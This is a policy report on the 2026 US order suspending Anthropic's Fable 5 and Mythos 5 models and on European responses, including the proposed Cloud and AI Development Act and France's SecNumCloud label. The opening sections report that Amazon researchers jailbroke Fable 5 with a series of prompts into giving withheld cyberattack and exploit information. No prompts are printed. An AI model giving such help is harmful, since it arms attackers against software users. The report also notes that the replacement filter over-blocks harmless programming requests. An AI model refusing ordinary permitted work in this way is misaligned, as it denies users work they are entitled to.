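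The jailbreak came from Amazon, according to press reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable 5 should have withheld. Accounts differ on whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. As a large investor in Anthropic, Amazon had little to gain from a ban, although it also sells its own models. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of having used the same method, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

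The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that the jailbreak was narrow. He may have seen the calls as a technical discussion while the officials thought they were giving a final warning.

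The relationship was already bad because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

Anthropic has published the more detailed case on the technical question. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If so, the order did little to keep these capabilities from attackers, who could get them from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check. The government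 has not published its own assessment.

### The legal power behind the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, privately tell a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation, so a company without a licence must stop exporting the item. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

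It is uncertain whether the law allows this. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The rule applies only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. But this reply is weakened because the rules exclude compiled programs from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work back from them to the original code.

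The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter's restrictions covered people from every country. Just Security, a law and policy journal, called that breadth unprecedented.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis more plausible. The rules define technology broadly enough that they may cover a model's answers if those answers help someone build controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. He doubted this would justify a ban on all foreign use unless the government could show that Anthropic's safeguards did not work. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before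 the department withdrew the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control office, told a congressional hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally take part in decisions on export licences. Kessler would not say whether Jassy had called the White House, but told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had assessed the risks itself, and pointed to its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

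### What customers lost

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Access through the large cloud companies ended too. On the same day, AWS added a note to its own announcement saying that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the two models (InfoQ, 2026). The British broadcaster LBC quoted AWS as saying that this applied to "all users in all regions". When the order ended, Anthropic promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry platform, and did so soon after Fable 5 returned.

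Using a data centre in Frankfurt, or having contracts with two cloud companies, therefore did not protect a European customer. An order to Anthropic affects every cloud that sells Claude, so an agency that wanted a safeguard would need a model from another developer, probably one outside the United States.

The interruption lasted 19 days and did limited damage, partly because the models had been on the market for only three days. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked, so most customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for software that switches automatically to a supplier's newest model, since such software might stop working or keep sending requests to a restricted model. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5,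 but he gave no examples of harm in the remarks Nolan reported. A ban on a model that agencies had used for two years would do them far more harm.

Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water. If Anthropic is right that no other model was as good at finding and exploiting software flaws, organisations that used Mythos to defend their systems had no equivalent replacement.

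### How service returned

Anthropic trained an additional filter, which it said blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said the government's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The US lifted the order with conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed.

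Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before release. It will share information about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued work already under way. Still, acting as a regulator, the US government obtained promises on testing and incident reporting that its announcements of the $1 AI deals had not mentioned.

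The government also put pressure on other developers. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary arrangement under which developers can offer a model to the government up to 30 days before wider release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the arrangement. It is hardly voluntary if companies risk a ban by staying out.

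### The EU's response

The European Commission first responded publicly on 14 June. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. The Commission announced no countermeasure, and it probably could have done little quickly, since the AI Act lets it restrict a model but not restore access to one.

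The Commission had more at stake than most customers. It had negotiated with Anthropic for weeks over access to Mythos and received an offer in early June, but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also left ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, without the models. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that the EU then had to negotiate with the White House over a product a private company wanted to supply.

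ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, more than two months after the order ended. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency also had two of OpenAI's models by then. ENISA got Mythos 5 well after Anthropic's American partners did, though the delay may have had ordinary causes, such as security checks.

The order exposed a weakness in Europe's plans for supervising AI. If the AI Office demands access to a model for testing and American law forbids the developer to give foreigners access, the developer has to break one of the two laws. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that the administration had not published the framework it had drawn up since June, and that it was unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other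 governments. If it does, European regulators may see the most capable models only after American officials have approved them.

### The "trusted partner" talks at the G7

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still off. They discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. A diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), which is based on the Reuters report. Most of the discussion was with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner.

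President Emmanuel Macron of France pushed hardest for a scheme and discussed options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). In their joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked officials to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

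The allies did not get assured access. The United States later ran a "trusted partner" programme giving companies early access to advanced models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about how it works.

In the last week of June, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of critical minerals and AI hardware. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the White House was still restricting Europe's access to AI models at the time. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior official for digital policy, went to Washington to sign, and his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that he came back without even an informal promise. Washington wanted European cooperation on minerals, so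 Viola had something to bargain with. By objecting to joining, France had already obtained informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips.

### Whether Washington has a "kill switch"

Many European politicians saw the order as proof that the United States can switch off technology Europe depends on. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Reiners thinks these fears are overblown. He believes the administration reacted hastily to a suspected jailbreak with the only tool it had, and that it could coerce its allies at less cost to America's most profitable companies if it wanted to.

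Much of the evidence about motive supports Reiners. The government made no demand of any ally, and the order interrupted service to Americans as well. The conditions for ending it concerned Anthropic's safeguards. The request to OpenAI also suggests that officials were worried about what the models could do, whoever made them. Reiners is also largely right about the lack of other legal tools. The previous administration had put the weights of the most advanced models on the export-control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. The law behind most sanctions has an exemption for information, which could cover a chatbot's answers.

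But the order did not have to be so broad. The rule it cited concerned particular countries, and an order limited to those countries would have let Anthropic keep serving Europeans. Officials may have reasonably feared that Chinese users would pose as Europeans, but a ban on all foreigners affected British hospitals as much as the users it was meant to stop. The administration seems to have given little weight to the harm to allies.

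The fear of a kill switch also does not depend on Washington having a hostile motive. A ministry deciding whether to build a service on an American model needs to know whether Washington can stop it, how quickly, and who could prevent that. In June one department stopped two models within hours by sending a private letter, without review by other departments, and the government has kept the right to do so again. Reiners himself says Washington wants its allies' loyalty while keeping the option of using its dominance against them, and he urges it to guarantee access. The government could have given that guarantee at the G7 or when Viola came to Washington.

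European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* drew different lessons. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and operate its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could compete. He would instead secure access through contracts linked to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. A contract would not have helped in June, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the order, so his proposal depends mostly on the trade threats.

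Openly published models that a government can run on its own machines would be safer from a cut-off, since nobody can withdraw a copy the government already holds. Many of the best open models are Chinese, which raises other security concerns. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen also warned against relying on companies to keep releasing such models.

American interests limit how far Washington is likely to go. Kerry (2026), of the Brookings Institution, argues that the order undermined the administration's own plan to export American AI. Shutting off Azure or Microsoft 365 across an allied country would be far more damaging, because ministries and companies could not go back to the version they had used the week before, as Fable 5's users did, and American firms would lose customers for good. Closing one official's e-mail account or holding back one new model does the United States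 much less harm, so governments should expect narrow cut-offs like these more than a general one. European hosting would help with the e-mail account but not with the model, since a European cloud company that resold Claude would have lost Fable 5 on the same evening as AWS.

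## The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Fable 5, the European Commission proposed its main plan for protecting public bodies from foreign cut-offs. The *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would oblige public bodies across the EU to buy cloud services that meet common standards of protection from foreign control. It would also speed up the building of data centres and support European AI projects. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can still change or reject it.

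### The problem the Commission describes

According to the Commission, European companies' share of the EU's cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed flat since. Three hyperscalers from outside the EU hold more than 70%. European companies' revenue could still have grown, because the market was growing quickly. If the market had tripled over those five years, their revenue would have risen by about 55%. The figures also include private customers, so they are only a rough guide to how much governments rely on American clouds.

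The Commission is worried that foreign governments can use their own laws to demand data from these cloud suppliers, and can make them degrade or stop their services. The proposal lists lock-in as a means of political or economic pressure, along with sanctions, embargoes and monopoly prices.

The Commission argues that existing EU law does not deal with these powers. The Data Act makes it easier to leave a supplier but does little to create European alternatives. Several member states have written their own definitions of a sovereign cloud, so a company that qualifies in one country may not qualify in another. The hyperscalers have launched sovereign versions of their services, but the Commission believes these are still subject to foreign law.

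The Commission also concludes that the EDPS's enforcement of data protection law, which led public bodies to seek stricter contracts, "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes". This fits the Commission's own experience, since the EDPS's order improved its contract with Microsoft but the Commission still runs its offices on Microsoft 365.

### The four Union assurance levels

The Act would grade cloud services by four Union assurance levels, and each level would include all the criteria of the levels below it. Nearly every public body would have to buy services of at least level 1. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, and Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes what level 4 adds.

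| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Provider, equipment and customer data in the EU; outside support allowed with safeguards | Staff, subcontractors and support also in the EU | As level 2 | As level 3 |
| Staff | No rule on nationality | Buyer may ask for EU citizens | EU citizens | As level 3 |
| Ownership | Foreign owner allowed | Foreign owner allowed if it cannot reach the data, stop the service or impose sanctions | No foreign control, except from an associated third country | No foreign control, without exception |
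| Software | Current security standards | Full list of components, audits of foreign security code, a plan for replacing foreign suppliers | At least as level 2 | Provider controls every component, and no foreign company controls its development |
| Proof | Provider's own declaration | Independent audit | Independent audit | Independent audit |

Data can leave the EU if the public body explicitly requests it. Level 1 also requires foreign-owned providers to show that their home country's law does not make them report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This condition exists because a government with early notice of a flaw could use it for spying. Propp (2026) notes in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that China has such reporting rules and that American law on cyber incidents may also conflict with this condition. Propp is a former legal counsellor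 at the US mission to the EU and now also advises companies.

### Who decides which level applies

Each cloud service needs a level, and so does each public activity that uses the cloud. To get a level for a service, the provider applies to the national authority in the EU country where it has its main establishment. For levels 2 to 4, it must first hire an independent auditor, and it must submit the auditor's work for review every year. The authority has 60 days to examine the evidence, and the other member states then have 60 days to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission decides.

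Microsoft and Google run their European cloud businesses mainly from Ireland, and Amazon runs most of its own from Luxembourg. Those two countries would therefore probably make the first decision on most hyperscaler services. Both benefit from the companies' presence, which could make them lenient, though the right to object limits that risk. The auditors would work for the companies they examine, as do the firms that assess cloud products for FedRAMP in the United States. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and bars an auditor from selling the provider other related services for a year before and after the audit.

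Member states would decide which level each public activity needs, and EU institutions would do the same for their own work. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and every two years after that, they would have to identify the activities that help preserve "public order". These could be in critical sectors such as energy, health care and transport, or in defence, policing, border control and similar areas. Each of these activities would need level 2, 3 or 4, and everything else would need level 1. The Commission could overrule a member state that chose the wrong level. A public body that had to change supplier would get at most 12 months to move.

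The Commission would set the method, assess its own departments and correct national governments. It plans 25 full-time posts for the whole Act, which is few for reviewing 27 countries' assessments every two years, so it would probably have to concentrate on the most sensitive activities and accept most national choices.

A body may buy a service without the required level if no reasonable alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bidder, or if complying would cost a disproportionate amount. The Act does not define "disproportionate". If the cost of switching providers counts, the bodies most locked in to a hyperscaler would have the strongest case for staying with it.

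### Whether an American hyperscaler could qualify

All three hyperscalers should be able to meet level 1. Propp points out that their European subsidiaries already offer services that keep data in Europe, which covers most of what level 1 requires. The Commission expects about 70% of public contracts to need only this level, about 20% to need level 2, under 10% level 3 and roughly 1% level 4.

Whether an American-owned provider can qualify at level 2 depends on how strictly auditors read the criteria. A foreign-owned provider must show that it has taken the legal, technical and organisational measures needed to prevent foreign access to customer data. If auditors read this requirement literally, the CLOUD Act makes it very hard for an American company to meet, as Microsoft's legal director in France conceded to the French Senate. But an auditor might accept a service whose customers hold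 the only encryption keys. American sanctions are a separate difficulty, because encryption does not stop an owner from switching off a service.

Level 3 excludes companies under American control unless the Commission makes an exception for the United States. S3NS, a Thales joint venture that uses Google's technology, could pass this ownership test if Google has no decisive influence over it. Level 3 permits American software if the provider blocks remote features that could disrupt the service. But the ownership test also applies to subcontractors that help deliver the service, so S3NS would fail if Google's work on updates made it a subcontractor. Even if S3NS met Level 3, Level 4 would exclude it because Google controls the development of the software.

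### The exception for associated third countries

The Commission could declare a country outside the EU an "associated third country". Companies from that country could then apply for level 3, although they would also have to meet safeguards much like those that level 2 sets for foreign-owned providers. The country must satisfy all six conditions:

1. The EU has decided that it protects personal data adequately.
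2. Its laws do not give it control over cloud companies in ways that conflict with EU rules on foreign access to non-personal data.
3. It cannot make a cloud company degrade or stop a service, or enforce sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
4. It does not hold back the most advanced technology.
5. Its market is open to European cloud companies.
6. European cloud companies can compete for its public contracts on equivalent terms.

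The United States meets the first condition only in part, because the EU's adequacy decision covers only certified American companies. It probably fails the second because of the CLOUD Act and the third because of its sanctions law. The June order against Anthropic's models would be a strong argument that it fails the fourth as well. An agreement with the EU on access to evidence could help it meet the second condition, but Propp reports that talks, which began in 2019, have stalled under the second Trump administration.

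While drafting the Act, the Commission discussed it with Japan, Switzerland and Britain, which all have adequacy decisions and are more likely candidates. But the third condition could be a problem for them too, since all three can order their companies to enforce sanctions. That would depend largely on whether the Commission considered only sanctions that differ from the EU's own.

### How the Act treats AI services

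Under the Act, remote access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, so a ministry that subscribes to a chatbot, or sends documents to a model in a supplier's data centre, would need a service with the required assurance level. The AI system itself and its underlying model are excluded. Auditors would check where the machines are, who runs them and who can read the data, but not who trained the model or how safely it behaves.

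It is therefore unclear whether the levels would protect a public body from another order like the one against Fable 5, which was directed at the developer and so affected the model on every cloud. If auditors examined only the hosting, a German cloud company could earn level 3 for a service built on an American model that the US government could order withdrawn overnight. If they treated the developer as a subcontractor, the same service would not qualify for level 3. Public bodies that need level 3 would then have to use European models, or openly published ones run by a European company.

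Encryption protects data less well in AI services than in storage. A ministry can hold the only key to its stored files, but a model has to process the text of a document to summarise it, so the provider's machines must decrypt it first. Some chips can isolate the text while it is processed. Auditors would have to decide whether this isolation is enough to prevent foreign access.

### A worked example

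Suppose a national health agency runs the system through which doctors send prescriptions to pharmacies. It wants to move the system to a cloud that includes an AI tool for spotting dangerous combinations of medicines. The member state would assess the activity on the three points the Act lists.

- The data are highly sensitive, because they reveal the illnesses of millions of people.
- A foreign intelligence service could use them to blackmail officials or soldiers.
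- If the system stopped, pharmacies would be unable to dispense many medicines within hours.

In this example, which uses invented scores, the state concludes that the system needs level 3, and four companies bid for the contract. The agency gives up to 105 points for price and quality and up to 15 for "Union added value", which rewards bidders for using European technology, research and hardware.

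| Bidder | Level | Price and quality (105) | Union added value (15) | Total (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's Irish subsidiary | 2 | 98 | 3 | 101 |
| Joint venture using American software | 3 | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| European cloud company A | 3 | 80 | 13 | 93 |
| European cloud company B | 3 | 70 | 14 | 84 |

The hyperscaler cannot take part at level 3, so company A beats the joint venture by one point. The added-value points reversed the joint venture's eight-point lead on price and quality. The Act's requirement that the criterion be "ancillary and not decisive" is a problem because any points can decide a close contest. The joint venture would have grounds to challenge the award.

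If the state had chosen level 2, the hyperscaler could have bid and would have won with 101 points. Company A was 18 points behind on price and quality, so it would have lost even if it had earned all 15 points for added value and the hyperscaler none. The choice of level therefore affects the result much more than the scoring does. The 15-point limit appears only in the Act's introductory recitals, as a maximum that buyers could consider, so an agency that prefers its American supplier could make the criterion worth a single point.

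### The criticism that the Act changes too little

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026), a report published in November, concludes that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European suppliers. Zuzanna Warso is at Open Future, a European think tank, and Kristina Irion teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam. Their main objection is to the public-order test, which leaves about 70% of public activity at level 1 without an assessment of its risks. For a city's school records or housing files, this could mean that no one ever assesses what would happen if the service stopped.

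The Commission answers that protection should be proportionate, since most public services do not need the strictest level. Stricter rules would also raise costs for towns with simple needs, such as publishing a swimming pool's opening hours. This reasoning holds for each service on its own, but assessing one activity at a time is likely to miss the considerable influence a foreign power would have if it could interrupt thousands of ordinary services at once.

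Warso and Irion also fear that the levels would limit what public bodies can require. For example, a city that wanted a level 3 service for its housing files might have no legal basis for excluding cheaper level 1 bidders. Warso and Irion would let public bodies require higher levels outside public-order activities.

Warso and Irion think level 2 leaves room for sovereign cloud offers involving American hyperscalers, whereas Propp stresses the legal difficulties it creates for those companies. Both can be right, because the criteria require proof of protective measures, and auditors may accept measures that would fail in a real dispute. Warso and Irion's concern is more serious for a government, which would learn that an audit had been too lenient only when an American order arrived.

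Another gap is that the criteria cover software but expressly exclude chips and servers, although a European cloud running AI models usually depends on American processors. The Commission probably left hardware out because including it at the top levels might leave no qualified bidders. It had already accepted, when buying its own sovereign cloud, that full independence in hardware was unrealistic for now. Warso and Irion nonetheless want the Act to assess critical hardware.

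The clearest drafting problem is in the limits on AI training. From level 2 upwards, nobody may use "data generated by using the audited service" to train an AI system that a foreign state or a company established outside the EU operates. This plainly covers records of how staff use a service, but it may not cover the letters and case files they upload, which are usually more sensitive. The rule also does not expressly stop a provider from training its own models on customer data inside the EU. An American company's Irish subsidiary is established in the EU, so the ban might not apply to it. Level 1 has no such rule, so most public contracts depend on data protection law and whatever terms the buyer negotiates. Warso and Irion propose a ban on training any AI system with customer data unless the public body explicitly agrees.

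They also object to the Commission's power to settle disagreements and choose associated countries, because Washington could press it in trade talks to be lenient. They would have an independent board of national authorities coordinate national decisions. They would also require the Commission to consult the public and publish its reasons before recognising a country. Publishing the reasons would not remove the pressure, but it would make a purely political exception harder to defend.

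### The industry's objections and the Commission's reasons

Trade associations representing technology companies from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia make the opposite complaint. They wrote to EU governments asking for a revision that is non-discriminatory and open to trading partners. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* (2026) observes that a provider's ability to meet the requirements depends less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home country. Propp contrasts the Act with FedRAMP, under which a foreign company can qualify for the highest security level.

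The Commission acknowledges that Levels 3 and 4 treat companies differently based on who owns them. It relies on an exception in the World Trade Organization's agreement on public purchasing that lets governments restrict access where necessary to protect public order or safety. It argues that an American company cannot remove the risk through better engineering, because the risk comes from the law that binds the company's owner.

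The Commission weakens this defence by also aiming to raise European companies' market share by 2035, which lets opponents present the security rules as industrial protection. The Commission replies that the Act has two separate objectives with separate legal bases, and that most contracts stay open to foreign companies. It estimates that the reserved levels, 3 and 4, cover at most about 11% of contracts, while the French company OVHcloud says European providers need 15% of public purchasing reserved for them to reach a competitive scale.

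The law firm CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* questions whether the danger justifies the effort, because legal safeguards limit the CLOUD Act and few cases have become public. The small number of cases is weak evidence, since American courts can forbid a company to tell its customer about a demand. The risk of interruption is better documented than the risk of data access. If a level 3 service costs an agency an extra €2 million a year and a sudden cut-off would cost it €100 million, the extra spending is worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off exceeds 2% a year. That spending may be sensible for a prescription system but would be wasteful for a museum's ticket office.

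The Commission accepts that public authorities and companies will face compliance costs, but expects cheaper computer systems and faster purchasing to make up for them. The savings may take years to appear, while audits and migrations have to be paid for at the start. Inside Global Tech warns that providers will not know which levels they need until member states finish their assessments, and that authorities may put off moving to the cloud in the meantime. It also expects countries to set different levels for similar work, although the Commission's template should reduce this.

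The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, argues that no provider of major cloud or AI services can credibly promise freedom from foreign influence, because control over chips, software and AI models matters as much as the provider's nationality. This is a fair criticism of level 4 but is less persuasive against the lower levels. It overlaps with Warso and Irion's point about hardware. A European cloud with American chips could lose future supplies, but its existing machines would normally keep running, so a government would have more time to respond than if a provider closed its account.

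European ownership does not remove every legal conflict either. Propp notes that Canadian prosecutors have ordered OVHcloud to hand over data, and that the company acknowledges complying with the CLOUD Act and similar laws. Several EU countries, including France and Ireland, can also demand evidence stored abroad. A European provider with a large American business may therefore face some of the pressures that the proposed Act is meant to exclude, so level 2 requires such a provider to separate its foreign subsidiaries from its European company.

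### Where Parliament and the Council stand

The proposal is at an early stage. The Council began examining it under Ireland's presidency, which started on 1 July 2026 and aimed to produce a progress report by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *The EU's proposed CADA*. Such a report records how far governments have got but does not set a negotiating position. By early December, the Parliament and the Council had not agreed a common text.

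The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes the Commission's proposal as a response to calls from both Parliament and the Council for stronger digital sovereignty. In December 2025, the Council specifically asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services. Propp adds that most of the northern governments that once resisted French plans for European cloud companies now favour reducing dependence. Inside Global Tech still expects the sovereignty rules to be among the main disputes in the final negotiations.

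Companies are lobbying both for and against stricter rules. Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies, calls for mandatory assessments and services at level 3 or 4 for organisations in highly critical sectors in its *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). This would extend the strictest rules to many private companies. The Commission proposed voluntary assessments for them, with a power to make the assessments mandatory later. American cloud companies have taken their concerns to the US Commerce Department, which has quietly begun talks with European officials. By June the Trump administration had criticised the EU's other digital laws without retaliating against them specifically, but the Act would affect the hyperscalers' sales more directly than a fine does.

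Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption. On that timetable, most of the rules would apply from late 2028, when the first risk assessments would also be due. A public body that then had to change supplier might not finish moving until late 2029. Until then, the Act can influence purchases only if public bodies choose to avoid long contracts with suppliers that may not qualify.

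### Whether the Act gives the EU a hold over AI developers

The Act would give the EU some influence over how developers deliver their services. A developer that sells a chatbot directly to public bodies would need an EU establishment and European machines and data storage, even at level 1. A developer that refused would lose most public customers in 27 countries. A single ministry could rarely obtain these procurement conditions, and they would apply to OpenAI or Anthropic as much as to a large cloud company.

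None of the proposed Act's assurance levels would require a developer to report incidents, explain how it trained a model or let officials test a new version. The AI Office can demand some of this under the AI Act, but its powers do not depend on what governments buy.

Joint purchasing could give governments more bargaining power. The Act would let the Commission buy cloud services, software and AI systems for national authorities as well as for the EU institutions. The Commission expects to need about €6 million a year in fees, averaging 2% of spending, which implies purchases of about €300 million a year. That is ten times the yearly value of its current sovereign cloud contract and enough to interest a developer, but only about 0.1% of Microsoft's annual revenue. The Commission could use the joint contracts to ask for testing rights, but the Act does not require it to.

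Support for European developers might eventually give the EU a stronger position. The Act would let the Commission designate advanced AI projects that involve at least three member states, and the EU would, if it had enough capacity, match the computing time those countries contribute. The selection criteria do not include safety testing, though the EU could make it a condition of support.

Other parts of the Act could make public bodies more dependent on AI. National strategies would have to follow an "AI first" principle, under which organisations consider AI whenever they review how they work. Future of Privacy Forum's *CADA* describes the proposal as a law to promote AI as much as one on cloud sovereignty. If public bodies adopt AI faster while the strongest models remain American, they will rely more on American developers, mostly through level 1 services that the US government could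 still interrupt.

The Act would therefore do more to reduce exposure than to create bargaining power. A ministry that kept its most sensitive systems on a level 3 cloud could worry less about an American order during an EU dispute with Microsoft or Google. This might make European regulators bolder, but trade pressure seems to have restrained them more than dependence has, and the Act could increase that pressure by taking contracts away from American companies.

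## France and Schleswig-Holstein: two ways of reducing dependence

France and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein began to reduce their dependence on American suppliers before the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. France lets French companies that meet a strict security standard run Microsoft's and Google's technology. Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's products with open-source software, which anyone may run and modify without buying a licence.

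### The SecNumCloud label

SecNumCloud is a label that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to individual cloud services. Most of the rules, which ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) sets out, cover ordinary security, such as a yearly audit by an approved firm. One chapter deals with foreign law and sets four main conditions:

1. The provider has its registered office, head office and main establishment in the EU.
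2. No shareholder from outside the EU holds more than 24% of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together hold no more than 39%. None of them has a veto or appoints most of the board.
3. Suppliers from outside the EU have no technical means of obtaining customers' data.
4. The provider can keep the service running without such a supplier, using its own skills or help available from at least two other companies. This condition does not apply if the supplier itself has the label.

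Two American investors with 20% each would break the second condition, because together they would hold 40%. The rules also make it easier to leave a provider, because the contract must let customers recover their data in a usable format, and cancel without penalty if the provider loses the label.

France has made the label compulsory for some data. A 2024 law requires state bodies that put particularly sensitive data on a private company's cloud to protect that data from foreign authorities. The decree that applies the law took effect in April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services*). In August the prime minister made SecNumCloud 3.2, the current version, the required standard (Clubic's *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (2026)). A body that had already started a project with another provider can get an exemption,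 which it can renew every year until a compliant French service exists. After that, the exemption can last up to 18 months.

Critics question whether nationality is the right test. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, argues that governments should start from security measures they can verify instead of a cloud's location. Ownership limits do not stop hackers, but they do address lawful orders to the owner, the risk the Commission cites in defence of its Act.

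### Who runs Bleu and S3NS

| | Bleu | S3NS |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Microsoft Azure and Microsoft 365 | Google Cloud |
| Owners | Capgemini and Orange, half each | Thales, with Google as a minority shareholder |
| Operator | Bleu | S3NS |
| SecNumCloud | Under way in October 2026, expected by the end of the year | Qualified on 17 December 2025 for three years |

ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) confirms that S3NS protects customers from non-European law. It covers infrastructure services, platform services and containers (packaged programs that run in much the same way on different machines).

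Bleu is behind schedule. ANSSI was expected to approve it in the first half of 2026, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*. LeMagIT's *Le cloud Bleu est là* reported in October that Bleu had become generally available with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. The first organisations were then moving to Microsoft 365 on Bleu, according to FrenchWeb's *Microsoft 365 dans le cloud Bleu* (2026), a sponsored article. Until ANSSI approves it, Bleu cannot meet the standard that the state now sets for its most sensitive data.

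Bleu's chief executive, Jean Coumaros, argues for this model in Capgemini's *From policy to platform*. He says customers keep the Microsoft products they know, so they don't have to retrain their engineers, and that moving from Azure to Bleu is much easier than moving to a different company's cloud. Some banks want Bleu as a backup in case an American supplier can no longer serve them. Like the Commission, Coumaros considers complete independence in hardware unrealistic.

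The same familiarity keeps customers locked in to Microsoft's technology, even though their data come under French control. Microsoft also sets the terms for supplying Bleu, so it can influence the price customers pay.

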